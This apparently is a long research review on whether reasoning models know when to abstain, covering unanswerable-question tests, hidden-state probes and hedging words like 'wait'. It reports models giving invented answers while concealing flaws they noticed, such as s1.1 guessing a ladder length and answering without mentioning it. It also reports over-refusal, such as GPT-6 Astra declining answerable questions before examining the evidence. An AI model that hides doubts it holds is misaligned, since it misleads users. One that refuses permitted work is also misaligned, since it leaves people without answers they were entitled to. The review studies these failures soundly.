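In one of the problems with the background deleted, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground. It wrote in its trace that the problem doesn't give the ladder's length and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and worked backwards from the four answer options. Its final reply was 6√2, option B, with no mention of the missing length.

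When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning traces as well as the replies, it found many more expressions of uncertainty. It also found them on more of the answerable questions, particularly for s1.1, whose traces often contain "Wait" and self-criticism. Doubt in a trace is therefore only a rough sign that the model has detected a real flaw in the question.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a model as detecting a flawed question only if its trace explicitly identified missing or ambiguous information. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so on 45% of unanswerable questions but declined to answer only 19%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking did so on 53% and declined 21%. Each model declined about 40% of the questions whose flaw it had detected. But in most failures to abstain, about two-thirds of R1-Distill's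 and 60% of Qwen3's, the trace never mentioned the problem.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the same failure in five open reasoning models. The researchers introduced faults into competition mathematics problems, such as a deleted condition or an ambiguous quantity. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The table shows how the models responded to 284 flawed problems, and how the researchers' intervention changed the results.

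| Model | Declined | Gave an answer | Never finished | Declined, with intervention | Accuracy on sound problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 28% | 55% | 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 25% | 54% | 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 25% | 38% | 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 17% | 36% | 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 18% | 28% | 78% | 67% → 65% |

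In all five models, the most common failure was reasoning until the 10,000-token limit without giving an answer. Many of these traces returned repeatedly to the missing information. Failing to stop in this way is different from overconfidence in the usual sense.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed runs at intermediate points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the runs that had never finished, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. It did so less often in the runs that had ended in an invented answer. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. That question presupposes a flaw, so it tests whether the model can find one when told to look, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

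The researchers also trained a probe on the models' hidden states to distinguish flawed problems from sound ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and, for most models, exceeded 80% by the end. The hidden states partly reflect the text the model has already written, so a trace that mentions a missing condition gives the probe much of the information it needs to classify the problem. The result supports the conclusion that the models had information about whether a problem was flawed, but it doesn't show that they had more than their traces contained.

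For the intervention, the system ran the probe after each segment of reasoning. If the probe classified the problem as likely unanswerable, the system inserted a strict instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything was undefined or missing, and it could also end the reasoning early. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the instruction alone raised abstention from 17% to 43%. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised it only to 26%, and invented answers became more common, so the model also needed a push toward declining.

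Accuracy on sound problems hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out unnecessary refusals. The models already failed on 30% to 39% of them, and declining those instead would not lower accuracy. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the intervention on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a prompt that already told it to stop once it found information missing. Abstention stayed at 79%, and with the intervention the model declined a third of the answerable questions.

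### The effect of a simple instruction

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing situations in which a model should not answer. With this prompt, both chat and reasoning models abstained more often, without refusing many more answerable questions. They consider the prompt a practical aid that does not fix a deeper inability to reason about uncertainty.

The result can also be read more favourably. A general instruction does not specify which questions are flawed, so if the additional refusals fall mainly on flawed questions, the models must already have been able to recognise many of them, at least when prompted to check.

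Gu and colleagues provide figures for this. They told their two models to check first whether a question contained everything needed to answer it. R1-Distill's abstention on flawed questions rose from 19% to 53%, and Qwen3's from 21% to 66%. Both models still answered about 99% of the sound questions, although accuracy on these fell by about three points. The models noticed more flaws than before, and they now declined more than 90% of the questions whose flaw they had noticed. (Training can close nearly all of the remaining gap between noticing and declining.)

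Giving the check to a separate process can have a similar effect. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a study of tax questions containing contradictions, one model call solved the problem while another only looked for contradictions and could overrule the first. This recovered 70% to 83% of the abstentions, and accuracy on sound questions fell by at most 5.1 points. The models' difficulty thus seems to depend partly on their task, since a model that has to solve a problem tends to supply whatever is missing.

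### Consequences for the two explanations

The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested declined flawed questions less often than the chat models they came from. Both explanations imply that reasoning models decline such questions more often.

The results are evidence against the idea that these models learned a general habit of hedging. Such a habit should be easy to see on questions where declining is always right, especially when the trace already contains many expressions of doubt. But the models used cautious phrases in the trace and then left them out of the answer. Training may still have taught newer models a narrower habit of declining particular kinds of question, such as obscure factual ones.

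The results also weaken the self-knowledge explanation's assumption that a model with better information will use it when deciding whether to answer. In these tests, models often gave a good reason to abstain but answered anyway. This makes it more plausible that newer models that refuse selectively, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, have mainly learned to act on information that older models also had.

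Tests with unanswerable questions give only indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because noticing that a problem leaves out the length of a ladder, for example, requires careful reading but no knowledge of one's own memory.

### Results for newer models

Reasoning still does not reliably help in tests of models from 2026. BullshitBench measures how often models object to questions built on nonsense. According to Steel's *Specialized agent benchmark*, a panel of three models judges whether each reply rejects the premise, questions it but goes along with it, or accepts it. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that turning reasoning on made several model families worse at detecting nonsense, and suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they are given.

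The same test shows large differences between developers. OpenAI's detection rate rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time in late 2025. Google's rate fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer the factual questions in AA-Omniscience far more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. A general increase in caution would have raised both rates, so Google's changes seem to have affected factual recall in particular.

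Models that control robots also often fail to decline when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as worded, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39% of them. Better prompting raised the abstention rate of a Google model designed for robots from 16.5% to 93.6%. However, every instruction called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

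Two studies from late 2026 found the opposite problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. High abstention that barely rises when the answer is removed looks like hedging, but ignorance would produce the same result, because a model can notice that the correct option is missing only if it knows what that option is.

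*EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about changes in land, using satellite images. The agents could always reply that the evidence was insufficient. This was the correct reply to 12 of the questions, which each model answered three times, and ten models each gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs. The low abstention rates of early 2025 are therefore not typical of current models, at least when the test offers abstention as an option.

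Some of these models also declined many questions they could have answered. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 8.1%. When they did answer, Astra was right 98% of the time and Sol 78%. Per hundred runs, Astra gave about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one, and Sol gave about 72 right and 20 wrong. If the two models are equally able, Astra's extra refusals were selective, but they eliminated more right answers (about 31) than wrong ones (about 19).

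Across all questions of this general type, Astra usually abstained after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image, and took longer when it answered. It declined 25 of the questions in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Because Astra often declined before seeing the evidence, these refusals probably reflect the kind of question more than any doubt that arose while working on it.

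## Reading correctness from hidden states

Researchers train probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. A probe may find information about correctness that the model had but didn't use when deciding whether to refuse, which counting refusals can't show. If reasoning improves self-knowledge, a probe should predict correctness better after reasoning than before.

### How a probe works

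Each layer of a model produces a hidden state for every token, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers run the model on many questions and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They label it 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simplest probe then learns a weight for each number:

p(right) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. The sigmoid function turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new questions, using measures such as AUROC and ECE.

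*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes, like the one above, because a powerful classifier might learn to solve the problems itself. The study also keeps all the hidden states from one question in the same set, either training or test. States from a single reasoning chain resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them could recognize the rest. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of leak inflated results in an earlier paper by the same author.

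### Probing the answers inside a trace

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six open reasoning models. A long reasoning trace may contain several answers, because the model often reaches one, checks it and tries another route. The researchers split each trace into chunks wherever phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and judged whether it was right. The researchers merged any chunk that had no answer with a neighbour that did. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset yielded 6,259 chunks.

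The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk. The researchers considered both a small two-layer network and a linear version, and their selection procedure chose the linear one in 15 of 24 cases. On new problems from the same dataset, AUROC was generally above 0.7. It exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

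The table shows how probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B did on other datasets. Each cell gives AUROC, with ECE in brackets.

| Trained on | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MATH | AIME | Logic (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

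The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME they still ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were far off, so a threshold chosen on easier problems would withhold the wrong share of answers. The probe trained on school mathematics performed close to chance on logic questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict correctness before the model finished its answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at its peak. These percentages are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were right, so a classifier that always predicted "right" would have done about as well. AUROC, which does not have this problem, also rose toward the end of the chunk. But most chunks follow an earlier answer in the same trace, so the probe may partly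 have been classifying an answer the model had already given.

A comparison with the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favours the self-knowledge explanation. On MATH, the chat model's probe had a much lower AUROC and worse calibration than the reasoning model's, even when the researchers scored only the reasoning model's final answers. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the comparison covers only one pair of models on one dataset, and the chat model's probe had about a sixth as many training examples because the chat model gave only one answer per problem.

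Probes can also work very well on chat models, so a strong signal does not require reasoning training. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on MATH problems and measured an AUROC of 0.96 for the chat model Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Within the reasoning model, though, AUROC was only 0.69 after the first step of the trace, so the signal grew as the trace went on.

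### Difficulty and visible text

A probe can score well just by detecting hard questions. To rule this out, researchers can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

Kirin used a probe to read correctness from the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model on synthetic logic questions. An initial test used hidden states from just before the final answer line, but in 56% of responses the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore switched to the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated any conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

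On 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe, so difficulty could explain much of the probe's success. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected something besides difficulty. The same test on school mathematics was inconclusive.

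Yuan and colleagues also compared traces for the same problem. In the chat models they tested, wrong traces received higher error scores than right ones. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, and the difference was reversed but not statistically significant. Problem difficulty could therefore still account for much of that model's AUROC of 0.85.

A probe may also pick up information that anyone reading the trace could see. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On hard mathematics problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and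 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the probe used hidden information.

Kirin found an even smaller difference. A language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Yuan and colleagues report a large gap on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.79 and a text classifier's was 0.59. They conclude that the model conceals errors it has detected. But their text classifier relied on word frequencies, and a stronger classifier might have predicted correctness better from the same text.

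For abstention, it matters which errors a probe catches. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models from many points in their wrong traces to see whether they could still reach the right answer. The most common failures were on problems the model could hardly ever solve, even from the beginning. In other traces, the model could still have solved the problem until a single wrong step, and in the rest, another attempt could have succeeded from any point. With a cutoff of 50%, the larger model's probe accepted 47% of the wrong answers in this last group, but about 80% in each of the other two. An abstention rule with that cutoff would let through most wrong answers on problems beyond the model's ability.

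The result also depends on how the researchers train the probe. A second probe used the same hidden states, but its training labels for wrong traces were based on how often restarts succeeded. This reversed the order, so traces that another attempt could have fixed scored higher than those ruined by a single step. Hidden states can support several readings, so a probe's output is not necessarily a confidence level that the model computes.

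### New datasets

Zhang and colleagues' mixed results on other datasets are typical. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently between factual questions and mathematics in either direction. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia used only the question and transferred to every other dataset except GSM8K. Classifiers based on the question's wording did slightly better on trivia but much worse elsewhere, which suggests that the probe had learned more than which topics the model does well on.

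*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared probes with a simple baseline, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On unfamiliar data, only one method beat the baseline, and only in one setting. Researchers should therefore test a probe against this baseline on data unlike the probe's training set before claiming that a model has a general sense of whether its answers are right.

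### Readable information the model may not use

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by letting the probe decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning. On MATH, the system took the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This used 24% fewer tokens than the full traces, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6%. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy at a length where the probe's choice gave 87.4%.

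The researchers conclude that the model does not fully use the information in its hidden states. It often kept checking after the probe was confident, which is inefficient but different from giving an answer it should have withheld. Their experiment did not test whether the model gives an answer despite signs that it is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues tested the signal more directly by changing it. They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the hidden states of two chat models as they reasoned. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points and fell by 6 in one case. Blending in hidden states from correct traces worked worse, and an equal blend reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. They compare the signal to a thermometer because it can indicate an error but not fix it.

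Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a model small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target number, marking each time it backtracked. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers built steering directions in three ways and applied them in different parts of the model, but none consistently improved its reasoning.

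Despite these failures, a signal that is useless for repairing a calculation might still influence whether the model offers the result or abstains. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, changing one model's internal confidence signal did change how often it abstained.

### Whether the signal concerns the model itself

Another model's hidden states usually predict whether a model is correct about as well as the model's own states do. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models they compared were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On factual questions, a model's own states had a small advantage, which appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. The researchers think this advantage reflects each model's retrieval of its own memories.

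*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared two large chat models that had learned to judge answers. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right. The judge's ability evidently mattered more than any private access to the answering model.

Neither study examined hidden states during long reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Kirin's text reader, which nearly matched the probe. If that result holds more widely, much of the information a reasoning model gains about its answer is written in the trace.

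### Recognizing a name and recalling a fact

Before any reasoning, some models' hidden states indicate whether they know the subject of a factual question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, and found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "12 Angry Men" activated a feature for known names, while the invented "20 Angry Men" activated one for unknown names.

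This recognition happens at the last token of the name. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then retrieve particular facts. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in a small chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same intervention could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player, and it also weakened the heads that retrieve facts. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

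The features came from the base model, before the chat training that taught Gemma to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training used a recognition mechanism the model already had. If so, neither explanation fully fits Gemma, because it learned to refuse from examples but its refusals depend on real information about what it knows.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) identified a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question, so it answers anyway. Familiarity with a famous person's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the model knows obscure facts about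 them. A newer model could also decline more questions about obscure names simply by requiring more familiarity before it answers, with no contribution from its reasoning.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that self-judgment and recall are partly separate in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They taught new facts to seven chat models and asked each whether it could answer various questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of their yes-or-no judgments fell in six. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Further training on the judgments restored AUROC, so the models had to learn separately to judge what they now knew.

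In another experiment, Fu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B more and more of its own solution to a problem and asked each time whether it could solve the problem. Its judgments moved closer to a firm yes or no. The AUROC for predicting the model's final judgment from its early ones also rose along the trace. This shows that the model grew more certain, but not whether its certainty was justified.

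Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact after it has recognized the name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models could often recognize an answer they could not recall, and that thinking improved recall. In such cases, better recall would reduce abstention because the model would have an answer to give.

### Predicting the model's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether models know their own tendencies, such as how often they drop a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers measured these rates for 12 model configurations on nine tests, then asked each model to predict its own rates. For comparison, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

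When models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between their predictions and their own behaviour was 0.24. Predictions about AI agents in general did at least as well, at 0.28. Each model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as closely as its own (0.25 against 0.27).

The experiment tested three leading models with reasoning off and at low effort. Reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.33 for self-predictions and from 0.17 to 0.34 for predictions about a generic assistant. It seems to have made the models better at predicting how an AI system would respond to the questions, without improving their knowledge of themselves.

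These results mostly concern behavioural tendencies, not factual knowledge. One of the nine tests did measure the models' accuracy in 57 academic subjects, but only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, because the models scored worst in largely the same subjects. Self-knowledge could therefore barely improve a prediction, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can recognize the limits of its own memory.

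## Doubt in the written reasoning and what it predicts

Reasoning traces contain many phrases such as "wait", "maybe" and "I'm not sure". If these phrases reflect self-knowledge rather than a learned habit, they should be more common before wrong answers than before right ones. Reasoning models express doubt somewhat more often before errors, but this seems to be mainly because hard questions produce both doubt and errors.

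### How often models express doubt

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with other models, mostly chat models from the same families. They collected 15,282 traces on six benchmarks from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight models read only text, and the other seven also read images. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours, such as expressing doubt or correcting an earlier step.

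For each behaviour, they calculated what they call lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Lift is correlational. A behaviour may have a high lift because it helps the model, or because models tend to show it when they are already likely to answer correctly. The table gives results for text models on four behaviours. The second column shows how common each behaviour was on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the last two columns show differences in accuracy between traces for the same question.

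| Behaviour | Share of traces, other → reasoning models | Accuracy with / without | Lift (points) | Same question, chat model | Same question, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | 8% → 44% | 51% / 65% | −14 | −9.4 | +0.6 |
| Considers alternatives | 13% → 43% | 63% / 62% | +1 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Corrects itself | 13% → 55% | 71% / 59% | +12 | +7.8 | +26.7 |
| Certainty fits the reasoning | 68% → 66% | 99.6% / 20% | +80 | +51.8 | +30.5 |

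Reasoning models expressed doubt about three to seven times as often as the other models, depending on the benchmark. Averaged over the three text benchmarks, they expressed doubt in 40% of traces, compared with 7% for the other models. The two groups had almost the same accuracy (62% and 61%), so the extra doubt did not come from extra errors.

Expressed doubt can be treated as an alarm for errors, and its sensitivity and criterion can be calculated. The text reasoning models expressed doubt in 50% of their wrong traces and 35% of their right ones, compared with 12% and 5% for the other models. Sensitivity was 0.38 for the reasoning models and 0.49 for the others. The criterion was 0.20 and 1.43, where a lower value means that a model expresses doubt on weaker grounds. The reasoning models expressed doubt much more readily, but it did not distinguish wrong traces from right ones any better,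 which is the pattern expected in the wording of traces under the learned-hedging explanation.

The doubt still predicted errors somewhat. If the text reasoning models declined every question for which the trace contained doubt, they would answer about 60% of the questions, and their accuracy on those would be about 68% instead of 62%. Per hundred questions, this would remove about 19 wrong answers and 22 right ones, so it would be worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than keeping a right one.

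Two features of the data may make doubt look less useful than it is. First, reasoning traces are long, so they have more room for at least one doubtful phrase. Nyandwi and colleagues compared text traces of similar length and found that doubt was still more common in reasoning models, except among the shortest traces. Second, they recorded only whether doubt appeared anywhere in a trace. A trace that opens with "I'm not sure" and then resolves the doubt counts the same as one that ends in confusion, although only the latter gives a good reason to abstain.

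The association extends beyond small models. On GPQA, seven leading models were right 51% of the time when their visible response expressed doubt and 75% of the time when it did not.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Doubt can be correlated with errors across problems even if it doesn't predict which answers to a given problem are wrong. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem eight times, expresses doubt once, and is always right. It then attempts a hard problem eight times and is right four times. It expresses doubt in six of those attempts, and three of the six are right. Over all 16 attempts, its accuracy is 57% with doubt and 89% without. But within each problem, its accuracy is the same with or without doubt, at 100% on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one.

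To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 competition problems from two small models, the chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. For each problem on which some traces expressed doubt and others did not, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without doubt from the accuracy of those with doubt. The average difference was +0.6 percentage points in the reasoning model, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +3.4. In the chat model it was −9.4 points, and the interval excluded zero.

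The chat model's rarer expressions of doubt therefore helped predict whether a particular attempt was correct, while the reasoning model's frequent ones predicted almost nothing. This favours learned hedging. One weakness of the test is that the reasoning model got about 88% of these traces right. On any problem it always solved, the difference was zero whatever the trace contained, which pulled the average toward zero. But the same test found a difference of 26.7 points for self-correction, so it could still detect a strong signal.

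The contrast with self-correction suggests that revising a step matters more than voicing doubt about it. A model may reach a different answer if it finds a mistake and redoes the step, but not if it only writes "maybe" and carries on. Self-correction was also associated with a 39-point advantage among traces in which GPT-4o had identified at least one failure.

Doubt can help users even if it only marks hard questions. A user normally asks different questions and sees one response to each, so a phrase of doubt that is more common on hard questions is a reason to check the answer. A system that abstained on those questions would also avoid some errors. But doubt of this kind supports only the weakest claim about self-knowledge.

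Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, found a strong relation between hedging and error across different items. Four leading models labelled teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, for example as pressing a student for reasoning, and briefly explained each label. Among 30,300 labels, explanations for wrong labels were five times as likely as those for correct ones to rely on words such as "might" and "could". A simple classifier given only the explanations could identify most of the wrong labels. The explanations were short justifications rather than long reasoning traces, and the comparison did not control for difficulty, so much of the effect may come from hard remarks that led to both hedging and error.

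Instructions can also produce doubt unrelated to errors. Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident. On the competition problems, the share of traces with doubt rose from 55% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. Accuracy on another mathematics set fell from 58% to 46%. The prompt changed several things at once, so the doubt may not have caused these drops. But when nearly every trace contains doubt, its presence no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

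### Certainty that fits the reasoning

The largest lift in the table for text models is for traces in which the model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, so that it was confident when the reasoning was strong and uncertain when it was weak. Accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o judged that the two matched and 20% when it judged that they did not. Yet reasoning models achieved this match about as often as other models, and slightly less often on two of the three text benchmarks. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning has increased visible hesitation much more than well-placed confidence.

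This result may be inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it judged each trace. By the stated definition, a model that reasons badly and admits its uncertainty should pass even if its answer is wrong. About 31% of the wrong text traces expressed doubt, but GPT-4o passed only 0.6% of all the wrong text traces. It seems to have treated almost any wrong answer as a failure to match certainty to reasoning.

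The label reflects more than correctness, because GPT-4o gave it to only 3.4% of the text answers it considered lucky guesses, compared with 96% of traces with sound reasoning. But GPT-4o knew the correct answer when it labeled these traces, as it did in the same-question test, so the figures can't show how well a reader without the answer could use a model's apparent confidence. They are also weak evidence that reasoning models lack well-placed confidence, because a label given mostly to sound, correct answers will be about as common in any two groups with similar accuracy.

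### Cautious wording and internal confidence

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a model's wording with its own internal confidence instead of with the correct answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, did this for seven models and five datasets, which covered mathematics, science, law, expert questions and multi-step puzzles. They divided each trace into steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how assertive each step sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated:

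match = 1 − |assertiveness − internal confidence|

No direct measure of internal confidence exists, so the study used three estimates. The first combined the probabilities of the written tokens with hidden states, so that uncertainty in earlier steps carried forward. The second measured how strongly the model favoured its leading candidate for each token over the alternatives. The third came from cutting the trace just before a step, letting the model continue ten times, and counting how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

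Across the same whole traces, the rank correlation between assertiveness and confidence was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from candidate tokens, but only 0.10 when it was estimated from repeated continuations. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's wording follows its confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which estimate they used.

The wording also changed much less than accuracy did. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces got 63% of competition mathematics questions right, with an average assertiveness of 0.83. On a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right, but its average assertiveness fell only to 0.68.

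To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, which has questions from many academic subjects.

| Chat → reasoning version | Assertiveness | Confidence (hidden states) | Confidence (candidate tokens) | Match (hidden states) | Match (candidate tokens) |
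|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

After the training, both models sounded far less certain and questioned and corrected themselves more in their traces, but their internal confidence remained high. Their expressed certainty matched their internal confidence less closely by every measure in the table. This is close to a direct observation of learned hedging, because the models imitated traces full of hesitation and became hesitant in manner.

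The estimates based on token probabilities measure only how confident a model is in its next words. A model can be almost certain that those words should be "Wait, let me check" and still have real doubt about the answer. The comparison also leaves out accuracy, so it does not show whether the new hesitation appeared mainly in steps that led to errors.

Other training had the opposite effect. On the expert questions, the match between wording and token-level confidence was 0.55 for Qwen3-8B, which is already a reasoning model, and 0.79 for a model trained from the same base on DeepSeek R1's traces. The second model's match was closer because it sounded more confident and had lower token-level confidence. Reasoning training alone therefore does not make a model's wording match its confidence, and the result depends on the traces and the starting model. Prompting two reasoning models to express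 their own degree of confidence improved accuracy on average but barely changed the match.

A model might still use hedges consistently, but with its own meanings. For example, it could write "perhaps" whenever it is about 90% sure, and a reader who knew this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using the answers, rather than the traces, of 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, estimating confidence from agreement among repeated answers.

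A phrase's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 within one task and 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so the choice of hedge usually conveyed little. Much of the consistency between tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge, so whether this model hedged at all was more informative than which phrase it chose.

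### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 open models and intermediate checkpoints. They found that it nearly always came from training text, although a model that begins to write it more often during reinforcement learning can appear to have discovered how to question itself.

The clearest evidence that models can learn to solve far more problems without adopting the word "wait" comes from 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on competition problems rose by a median of 43 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 cases, the trained model still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 11% to 91% and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million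 tokens.

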